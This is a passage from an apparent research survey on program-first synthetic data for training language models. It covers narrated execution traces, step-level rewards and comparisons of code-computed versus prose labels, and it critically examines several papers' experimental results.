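*SyntheticAgentTraceQA* applies the program-first order to requests that need tool calls. It chooses a chain of calls, runs it, and only then has a model write the request that the chain would satisfy. Of 3,203 candidate chains, 2,587 (about 81%) ran validly. If a pipeline writes the requests first, rejected inputs and missing records show up only afterwards. *Toucan* (2025), a large dataset, uses this request-first order. Models write requests for real tool servers, other models judge the requests, and agents then try to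 carry them out.

A chain of tool calls, like a query, can run without errors and still produce a result no user would want. For example, a chain could look up the temperature in Oslo, get 12, and pass the 12 to a currency converter as an amount in euros.

Unlike the contents of a fixed database, some tool results also change over time. The delivery date recorded when the chain ran may be wrong a day later, so a verifier that calls the live tool again could reject a model that made the right calls. Storing and replaying the tool's replies solves this, but then the verifier has no reply for a model that makes different calls that work equally well.

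A request may also have more than one valid chain, for example if a parcel-tracking tool can find a customer's latest order by itself. Comparing final answers instead of chains avoids penalising the shorter chain.

*SyntheticAgentTraceQA* didn't train a comparison model on requests written before the calls, so its results can't show whether the order affects the trained model.

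## Written reasoning built from execution records

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written solution for every question, but a program's output supplies only the final answer. If a model writes the rest freely, a faulty step can go unnoticed. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (Jung, Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a solution that lists the permutations of "hrf" incorrectly and still reaches the correct output. A program computes every intermediate value it needs to reach its answer, so several pipelines record those values and have a language model put them into words.

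### Recording what the program did

An execution trace can come from a debugging tool or from probes, which are extra lines of code that print chosen values. Jung and colleagues used a debugger called Snoop, which logs each line as it runs and each change to a variable. In MIMIC, the pipeline in *The Imitation Game* that rewrites contest problems as exam questions, a model inserts probes at a few informative points, such as after a list has been sorted or when the best result so far changes. The probes may only print, so deleting what they print must leave the program's original answer. The prompt allows at most 20 printed lines.

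The grid solver from He and colleagues fills in a table of running totals. With a probe at the end of each row, it would print this for the example grid:

```
TRACE | row=1 | totals=2 9 12 13
TRACE | row=2 | totals=7 8 16 17
TRACE | row=3 | totals=10 14 16 25
TRACE | row=4 | totals=11 15 22 24
24
```

The last line is the program's ordinary output. A debugger would log all 16 cell updates and the loop steps around them. A 7×7 grid would need 49 updates.

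### Turning the record into prose

MIMIC gives the narrating model the question, the answer, the code with its probes, and the printed output. The model must write numbered steps with one operation each, in the terms of the story and without mentioning code. One step for the grid might read: "The lowest total on reaching the 1 in the second row is 8, because the total so far is 7 coming from the left and 9 coming from above."

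The trace contains the 7, the 8 and the 9, but not the comparison, which the model has to work out from the code. In one of MIMIC's examples, the task is to join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the string that comes first alphabetically. The trace contains the fragments, their sorted order and the result, fqkqzbz. The written solution justifies the order with four comparisons, such as fqk coming before qkf. All four are correct, but the trace does not guarantee this, because the narrating model added them.

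To measure how much a trace helps, Jung and colleagues ran Python programs from an educational collection and had Qwen3-32B narrate about 15,000 execution traces. The same model also wrote solutions without seeing a trace. OpenAI's o3 checked the steps of 200 samples and found no errors in 91.5% of the narrated traces, compared with 73.0% of the freely written solutions. The final answer was right in 98.3% of the narrated traces and 87.3% of the freely written solutions.

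The traces therefore removed about two thirds of the solutions with faulty steps. Roughly one narration in 12 still had an error, according to o3, although the debugger had recorded each run exactly. Narration can misstate what the program did, just as the wording step can change the problem the program solved.

### Checking the prose against the trace

Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like You Execute*, checked each narration, or rationale, against its trace. Their pipeline has four steps.

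1. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, writes five programs and 25 tests for each problem. The pipeline runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It multiplies the size of each group by the number of tests passed and takes a program from the group with the highest score.
2. A debugger records the chosen program running on one test.
3. The same model narrates the run forwards, from the input to the output, and backwards, from the output to the input.
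4. A model picks out the variable names, values and branches mentioned in each sentence. An algorithm then looks for them in the next 15 steps of the trace or in the program's current state. The final answer must also match.

The check rejected about 30% of the rationales. One described a search for 5 in the list 1, 3, 5, 7 that reached the 5, then took the branch for a number that is too large and reported 5 as missing. The trace showed that the program had found it. After all the filtering, 54,000 rationales remained.

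The check tests whether the values in a rationale appear in the trace, but it may not catch a false relation between them. In the grid, the last cell of the second row holds a 4, and the solver gets its total of 17 by adding 4 to the 13 above. A rationale with the false step 16 + 4 = 17, using the 16 on the left, would probably pass, since 16 and 17 are both in the trace.

Backward rationales can also contain deductions that the output doesn't support. One example asks which list and number of threads make a sorting program return −2, −1, 0, 3. Any of the 24 orderings of those numbers would work, but the rationale "deduces" that the program had joined [−2, 3] to [−1, 0], which only someone who had seen the trace could know. Although every value in the rationale is true, fine-tuning on it would teach a model to present an impossible deduction as reasoning.

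Thakur and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several kinds of data built from the same 25,000 problems. LiveCodeBench-Exec tests whether a model can predict what a program returns, and HumanEval tests whether it can write a program.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench-Exec | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 62.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 52.7% | 69.0% |
| Model-written reasoning, picked by a judge model | 59.3% | 75.5% |
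| Narrated traces, one program and one test per problem | 62.1% | 77.0% |
| Narrated traces, programs chosen by agreement | 68.2% | 81.5% |

They conclude that execution matters most, but on the first test, traces from a single unchecked program beat model-written reasoning by only 2.8 points, and choosing the program by agreement added another 6.1. A correct program may matter so much here because the question includes both the code and a description of the task in words. A trace of a buggy program is still a true account of that code, but the program would contradict the description.

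They also argue that verified data matters more than volume, because an 8-billion-parameter Granite model scored 44.9% after training on 25,000 rationales and 34.1% after training on all 54,000. But both sets had passed the same check, and the smaller one contained only problems that the untrained model had failed, so the comparison shows the value of choosing harder problems, not of verification. This selection made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 67.0% and 66.5%.

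### Rewarding correct intermediate values

In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on narrated traces can teach a model to match the narrator's text without understanding the program. They instead turn the trace into questions with exact answers and use them in reinforcement learning. Some questions ask which line runs next, and others the value or type of a variable. For the grid solver, a question might ask for the total stored at the second cell of the second row, which is 8.

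The reward combines the final output with the intermediate questions:

R = 2 × ((1 − α) × R_final + α × R_steps)

R_final is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise. R_steps is the share of sampled intermediate questions (at most ten) that the model answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that correctly answers 24 and gets seven of ten intermediate questions right earns 2 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 1.7. If it incorrectly answers 25 but gets eight intermediate questions right, it earns 0.8.

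When the task is to find an input that produces a given output, more than one input may be correct, so Tang and colleagues run the program on each proposed input and accept it if it produces that output.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 30,000 questions with solutions from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 30,000 questions. They also trained a version rewarded only for final answers.

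| Test | Final answers only | Intermediate questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which line runs next | 51.4% | 73.0% |
| Predicting variable values and types | 67.2% | 74.5% |
| Predicting outputs (CRUXEval) | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| Predicting inputs (CRUXEval) | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Average of all seven tests | 76.3% | 80.8% |

The first two rows, which test the skills that the new questions train, account for about nine tenths of the total gain. Predictions of final outputs improved by only one or two points, and predictions of inputs got worse. Some of the improvement carried over to writing code. After a further round of training on programming problems, the version with intermediate questions averaged 57.1% on code-writing tests, against 54.9% for the version without them.

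### MIMIC's step reward

MIMIC gives partial credit in a simpler way. Its reward is

r = k / K

where K is the number of checkpoints in the reference solution and k is the number the model's attempt reached correctly. For the grid, the four rows of totals and the final answer would make K = 5.

Partial credit is most useful on questions that the model always gets wrong. If eight attempts all end in the wrong total, a reward based only on the final answer gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With the step reward, attempts that completed one, two or three rows correctly get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the update favors those that got further.

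The table compares the rewards on Qwen3-8B, using average scores for three groups of tests.

| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Final answer only | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Share of checkpoints, k/K | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 |

The step reward leads the final-answer reward by 1.4 points in general reasoning, but most of that lead comes from one of the six tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the step reward scored 48.5 against 42.6. It scored lower than the final-answer reward on two of the other five tests. The result is encouraging, but a small lead that depends on one test could easily disappear in another training run.

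Two other reward models, trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, reached 61.4 and 62.1 in general reasoning. *The Imitation Game* attributes its advantage over them to exact rewards that need no fallible model. But its appendix describes a judge, Qwen3-4B, that reads each attempt and decides which checkpoint the attempt reached. The checkpoints are exact, but the reward depends on a model smaller than the one being trained. Tang and colleagues avoid this dependence by asking explicit questions and comparing the answers with the trace.

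The step reward also favors the reference program's method. A model can correctly answer 24 by adding up all 20 routes through the grid, without ever writing down the row totals. A strict judge could give it less credit than an attempt that fills in three rows and then makes a mistake.

### When the rationale does harm

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, tested whether training on rationales helps a model use tools. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5 on 1,000 examples from *SyntheticAgentTraceQA*, their dataset of requests written after the tool calls had run. Each example also contains a rationale, in which a model explains how the recorded calls lead to the answer. In one version of the training, the loss included the rationale, so the model learned to reproduce it. In the other, the loss covered only the tool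 calls and the final answer.

The table gives the share of 200 test tasks on which each model produced a final answer within eight turns.

| Model size | Before training | Rationales in the loss | Rationales left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.0% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 17.5% | 86.0% |

These figures count all answers, including wrong ones. Even the 9-billion-parameter model trained without rationales matched only about 8% of the numbers in the reference answers, so its 86.0% does not mean it solved most of the tasks. The gap between the two kinds of training is still far too large for the choice of test tasks to explain.

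The 9-billion-parameter model trained on rationales made 6.7 tool calls per task, compared with 4.0 for the other version, and almost all of its calls ran without errors. It had apparently learned to make valid calls but not when to stop and answer.

Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the rationales may be at fault because they explain the recorded calls after the fact and need not match how a model would reach them. The narrator has seen what every call returned, but the model must choose its first call without those results. The backward rationale for the sorted list has the same flaw, but a forward narration of the grid avoids it because every total follows from numbers in the question. This may explain why Jung and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues found that training on narrated traces helped, though their models and tasks also differed.

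### Reasoning or a program's order of work

A trace records what a program did but not why its method works. The grid's row totals don't show why it is enough to keep only the path with the smallest total to each cell. A model could learn to fill in such tables without learning when to use one.

The form of the training text mattered a great deal in Jung and colleagues' experiments. Training Qwen3-4B on raw traces lowered its average over seven tests from 56.7% to 36.4%. On one set of mathematics questions, its score fell from 59.5% to 3.1%, presumably because the model had begun to write in the style of debugger output. Training on narrated traces raised the average to 58.5%, and training on model-written reasoning raised it to 56.9%. Both added about six points on BIG-Bench Hard, so the correctness of the steps does not explain that gain. Narrated traces had a clearer advantage on coding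 and science questions.

*The Imitation Game* reports a much worse result for what appears to be the same method, which averaged 47.2 on the paper's general-reasoning tests against 58.9 for the untrained Qwen3-4B. MIMIC was tested with Qwen3's long thinking mode off, whereas Jung and colleagues' untrained model wrote about 8,800 tokens per answer, which suggests that the mode was on. Jung and colleagues also developed a competing method, so their comparison is weak evidence that narrated traces do harm.

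*ExecVerify* provides the clearest sign of imitation. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only questions about variables, the score for predicting the next line was 54.6%, close to the 51.4% reached without any intermediate questions. Rewarding only questions about the next line raised that score to 74.7%, but the score for variables was 68.8%, close to the 67.2% reached without intermediate questions. Each kind of question mostly taught its own skill, although both skills are part of following a program.

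MIMIC's maze results were similar. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of narrated traces and mathematics solutions did not change its score of 22% on 100 small mazes, while reinforcement learning on MIMIC questions raised it to 40%. The narrations did help with text manipulation, where fine-tuning raised the score from 26.2% to 37.5%.

Imitating a program can still be useful if the program works in an order that a reader can follow. On a 7×7 grid, the table method computes 49 totals, which a model can write out. A brute-force program adds up 924 routes of 13 cells each. Both give the same label and an accurate trace, but the brute-force trace is far too long to teach from. Thakur and colleagues tell their narrator to summarise loops, which would shorten it to something like "after checking every route, the lowest total is 24". That summary is true but omits the work that the model being trained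 would have to do to find 24.

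## Training results: program-first against free-form data

Program-first data ought to produce better models than free-form data, because computed labels are usually more accurate than labels a model writes, and wrong labels harm training. But most experiments compare a program-first dataset with no training or with another program-first dataset, so they don't show how well free-form data would have worked.

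### Labels from code and labels from prose

He et al. ran the most direct test, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of reward. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a verifier that scored each reply. In the second, it wrote code to compute an answer, and a reply earned a reward by matching that answer. In the third, it solved each problem in prose, and its final answer became the label.

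The trained models were tested on BIG-Bench Hard and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with a much harder one that needs the same skill.

| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Verifier | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Answer computed by code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Answer written in prose | 68.8% | 14.3% |

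On BIG-Bench Hard, training on prose labels added 2.9 points, while training on the two code-based versions added 9.0 and 9.3. The reported error of about half a point covers variation in the model's replies but not differences between training runs, and each version seems to have been trained only once. Even so, a gap of six points is unlikely to be due to chance.

On the harder test, the three trained models did equally well, probably because the test is too hard for models of this size to show a difference. All three scored within 1.5 points of 13.1%, which is the score from always giving each task's most common answer.

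The experiment compares sources of labels, not whole pipelines. The questions appear to come from the same environments in all three versions, so the prose version avoids the other weaknesses of free-form data, such as ill-posed questions and a drift towards easy ones, but it also loses free-form data's main strength, its range of subjects.

The choice of questions favoured code. The pipeline's filters had kept tasks that are easy for a computer to check or solve and that Claude found harder as the difficulty rose. The remaining problems were largely ones that Claude tends to get wrong in prose. If its success rates at the five levels were 95%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 30%, as in the earlier illustration, and each level had the same number of questions, 38% of the prose labels would be wrong. He and colleagues don't report the actual share.

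They also left the errors in to compare how error-prone each method was. A developer using free-form data would normally take a vote or ask a judge model, which would remove some wrong labels along with many hard questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a 2026 model would solve more of these problems in prose. Either filtering the data or using a newer model would probably narrow the six-point gap, although a developer could widen it again by raising the difficulty settings.

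### Examples in the prompt

The label comparison used prompts with no worked examples. With three examples in the prompt, the untrained model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, while the score of the model trained with verifiers fell from 75.2% to 73.2%, shrinking its lead from 9.3 points to 2.8. The untrained model with three examples also scored higher than the model trained on prose labels did without examples.

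He and colleagues noticed that the untrained model relied heavily on imitating examples, so training probably taught it, in part, how to start on an unfamiliar task without one. A few examples can provide much of this useful skill without any training. He and colleagues don't report how the prose-label model did with examples, so the gap between label sources could be smaller when both models are given them.

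Training with verifiers raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 82.3% to 91.4%. On the 2024 AIME contest, the score rose from 9.8% to 14.0%, or a little over one more problem out of 30. The training set contained no mathematics collection. He and colleagues found little similarity between its questions and those in GSM8K, and they count the gains as transfer from logic puzzles to mathematics.

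But the mathematical generators of Stojanovski and colleagues, which are closer to the test, added only half a point on GSM8K. Their GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, whereas He and colleagues used none. Stojanovski and colleagues' much larger gain on MATH also came without examples. Differences in the training data could also explain the contrast, but large gains measured without examples warrant some caution.

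He and colleagues also mention a free-form result on GSM8K. Synthetic Data RL, which has a model write questions and answers for a chosen subject, reached 92.1%, slightly above the 91.4% from their program-first pipeline. The two scores seem to come from separate papers, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a free-form pipeline aimed at grade-school mathematics did at least as well as a program-first pipeline aimed at general reasoning. GSM8K problems are easy enough for a good model to label accurately, so computed labels should help least on them.

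### Code and judge models on agent tasks

A second comparison of reward sources covers larger models but a different kind of task. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, in synthetic environments. It compares three ways of deciding whether an agent succeeded. In the first, a judge model reads the record of the agent's actions. In the second, code compares the database before and after the task and checks the final answer. In the third, a judge model decides with the help of the code's findings.

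Code alone did better than a judge alone in only four of 12 comparisons, which covered agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four measures of tool use. On a test of function calling, code led by 3.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 4.5 at 8 billion, but trailed by 0.4 at 14 billion. On a test with tool servers, code did worse at every size, scoring 5.6 against the judge's 10.6 at 8 billion. The paper's summary that code improved on the judge fits the function-calling scores of the two smaller agents but not most of the other scores.

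Combining the two methods gave the best result on every measure except one, where it tied with using the judge alone. For example, the combination raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's function-calling score to 70.2, compared with about 65 for either method alone.

The explanation given is that strict code rejects good work when the environment has a fault or when an agent completes the task in an unforeseen way. The grid problem doesn't have this difficulty, since its lowest total is always 24. These results are therefore weak evidence about questions with one short answer, but they suggest that the six-point advantage of code in He and colleagues' test may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

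Unchecked environments are often faulty. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, which uses practice websites written by a model, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on the unverified sites. Small agents learned better on verified sites. Adding rewards for partial progress helped only a little on the unverified sites, because the progress checks were unreliable wherever a site was inconsistent. The same rewards gave the best results on verified sites. Code decided the rewards in every version, so the gain came from checking the environments, not from using code.

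### MIMIC against other datasets

*The Imitation Game* compares MIMIC, the pipeline that turns contest problems into exam questions, with a wider range of training data. The alternatives are the raw Codeforces problems with the same new inputs filled in but no story, the generated logic puzzles in *SynLogic* and Enigmata, and human-written training questions from GSM8K and MATH. None of these is a free-form dataset, so the experiment mostly compares different kinds of program-first data.

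The published average for general reasoning covers six tests, including MIMIC's own held-out questions, where a model trained on MIMIC has an advantage. Reinforcement learning on MIMIC raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.0 points on that test and by an average of 2.1 points on the other five. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, with the general average recalculated to leave out MIMIC's own test.

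| Training data | General reasoning, as published | Without MIMIC's own test | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| MIMIC | 62.7 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Raw Codeforces problems | 56.5 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| *SynLogic* | 56.3 | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| Enigmata | 56.6 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K and MATH questions | 57.8 | 61.0 | 68.3 |

MIMIC still comes first, but its gain over the untrained model falls from 3.8 points to 2.5. Most of its lead over the other datasets comes from DROP, which tests reading comprehension with arithmetic. The model trained on MIMIC scored 58.3 on DROP, compared with 50.5 for the untrained model and between 39.9 and 42.1 for models trained on the other four datasets. MIMIC's questions are stories with numbers embedded in the text, so they closely resemble DROP passages. On the four remaining general tests, the average is 66.7 for MIMIC, 66.3 for the GSM8K and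 MATH questions, and 65.5 for the untrained model.

The gain in mathematics also depends heavily on one test. MIMIC raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 28.3%, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the average. AIME has only 60 problems but counts as much in that average as GSM8K, which has 1,319.

In the same table, training on either puzzle collection lowered the model's general reasoning score to about three points below its starting point. Both collections get their labels from programs, as MIMIC does, so exact labels don't guarantee a useful dataset, and the type of task and its wording can matter more.

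He and colleagues also report a large lead over *SynLogic* on BIG-Bench Hard, 75.2% against 66.5%, but they took the 66.5% from the *SynLogic* paper. They found that the paper's method of extracting answers understated the untrained model's three-example score, which rose from 62.7% to 70.4% after they fixed it. The 66.5% is probably too low for the same reason.

The fine-tuning comparison between MIMIC and raw contest problems has another weakness. Qwen3-4B scored 61.6 in general reasoning after training on MIMIC, 45.1 after training on the raw problems, and 58.9 without fine-tuning. But the MIMIC set was by default half mathematics solutions from another collection, because training on a single source made models forget other skills. *The Imitation Game* describes no such mixture for the raw problems. If they were used alone, much of the 16.5-point gap could come from forgetting.

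In reinforcement learning, where the gap was 6.2 points, MIMIC's questions had passed through its difficulty filter, but the description of the raw set includes no such filter. The results may therefore reflect both the stories and better-chosen difficulty.

The paper's comparison also includes two earlier methods, CoE and TeaR, which build training data from programs or algorithmic problems too. Their rows add no evidence because they duplicate other rows. For Qwen3-4B, CoE's scores on all 13 tests are identical to those for fine-tuning on raw Codeforces problems, and TeaR's are identical to those for reinforcement learning on the same problems. The rows for a DeepSeek model repeat in the same way. The researchers may have used one experiment for both rows in each pair, or someone may have copied the wrong rows.

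The mathematics average for what appears to be the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model also varies. It is 69.1 in one place, 67.0 in another and 69.8 in a third, so differences of two or three points between datasets should carry little weight.

In a test of MIMIC's five task types, leaving out the questions on precise calculation lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 1.8 points in general reasoning, 2.4 in mathematics and 2.6 in code. The puzzle collections concentrate on logic, so part of MIMIC's lead in mathematics may come from including more calculation.

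### Fictional people and real questions

Programs can generate questions about an invented world, which makes it possible to test whether a model learns a skill or only recalls facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several places. One of its generators invents 25 people and writes a short article about each. A grammar then builds questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?", and a logic program finds every correct answer. The model receives all 25 articles with the question and may need up to nine steps to answer it.

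They made 10,000 training questions with this generator and 10,000 with each of three others, which produce arithmetic word problems, family trees and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. They used reinforcement learning to train four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each set, then tested them on 500 questions from each of five multi-hop benchmarks. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

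Every generated set improved benchmark scores, although none contained facts that would help answer the questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had relative gains of 56% to 131% after training on the invented people. The training questions came from fixed templates, but their stiff wording did not prevent transfer to naturally worded questions, at least for this skill.

Some of the gain could come from learning the required answer format, so Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the format alone. The table shows this control alongside their results for arithmetic word problems. All scores are F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

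| Model | Untrained | Reward for format only | Fine-tuned on generated solutions | Reinforcement learning on generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning clearly taught the smaller Qwen3 model something besides the format. For the larger one, the format reward alone produced 0.05 of the 0.07 gain, with standard errors of about 0.02. Kabra and colleagues attribute all the transfer in the Qwen3 models to learning to combine facts, which seems too strong for the larger model. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, went from 0.02 to 0.43 with the format reward alone, so its gains are weak evidence of better reasoning.

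Fine-tuning on the generators' own solutions raised accuracy on new problems of the same kind from 2% to 77% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 14% to 77% for Qwen3-1.7B, but HotpotQA scores barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on narrated programs can learn to imitate the text without gaining a broader skill.

The benefit was less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were stronger before training. Because of memory limits, Kabra and colleagues trained these two with smaller batches and fewer attempts at each question, eight and four instead of 16. The weaker results may be due to this set-up, or larger models may have less to learn from such simple questions.

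Training on real multi-hop questions gave better results than training on generated ones, and each benchmark's own training set gave the best results on that benchmark. This supports using generated data only where real questions are scarce. Kabra and colleagues ruled out training on questions written by a language model as costly and prone to errors, so their results can't show whether a free-form set of the same size would have done better or worse.

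### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Each of these experiments changes more than one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Which did better | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: labels from code or prose | Code, on one of two tests | The pipeline chose tasks that are hard by hand, and nobody filtered the prose labels |
| *Agent World Model*: code or a judge model | Mixed | Environments had faults that misled the code |
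| *The Imitation Game*: MIMIC or raw contest problems | MIMIC | Wording, choice of difficulty and, in fine-tuning, added mathematics data |
| *The Imitation Game*: MIMIC or puzzle collections | MIMIC | Type of task, wording and difficulty |
| Kabra and colleagues: generated or real questions | Real | Subject, wording and closeness to the test |

A cleaner design would vary the source of the questions and the source of the labels separately. The same writer model would produce two sets of questions from one list of topics, such as finding the shortest route through a network. It would word one set from programs and write the other freely. Each question would then get one label from code and one from a prose solution. For the freely written questions, the code would come after the question, as in the intermediate method. Training the same student separately on each of the four resulting datasets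 would show how much of any difference comes from the labels and how much from the questions.

The four datasets should have the same number of items, and training should run for the same number of steps on each. The prose labels should go through the voting or judging that a developer would use in practice, and people should check a sample from each dataset to measure its error rate.

Matching the datasets on difficulty, measured by how often the student model solves the questions, hides a weakness of free-form generation, its tendency to drift towards easy questions. Without matching, a gap in results could come from difficulty alone, which a better prompt might fix. Researchers can address both problems by running two comparisons, one with matched difficulty and one in which each pipeline is tuned to produce the best data it can on the same budget.

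The comparison also needs repeated runs. If scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The student models should include at least one from outside the Qwen family, because Qwen models can improve even from rewards that carry no information. The tests should include prompts with and without examples.

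The text-to-SQL experiment by Ji and colleagues comes closest to this design. It held the pipeline and the number of items fixed, but a model wrote the queries whether they came before or after the questions, so the experiment did not compare computed labels with labels written in prose.
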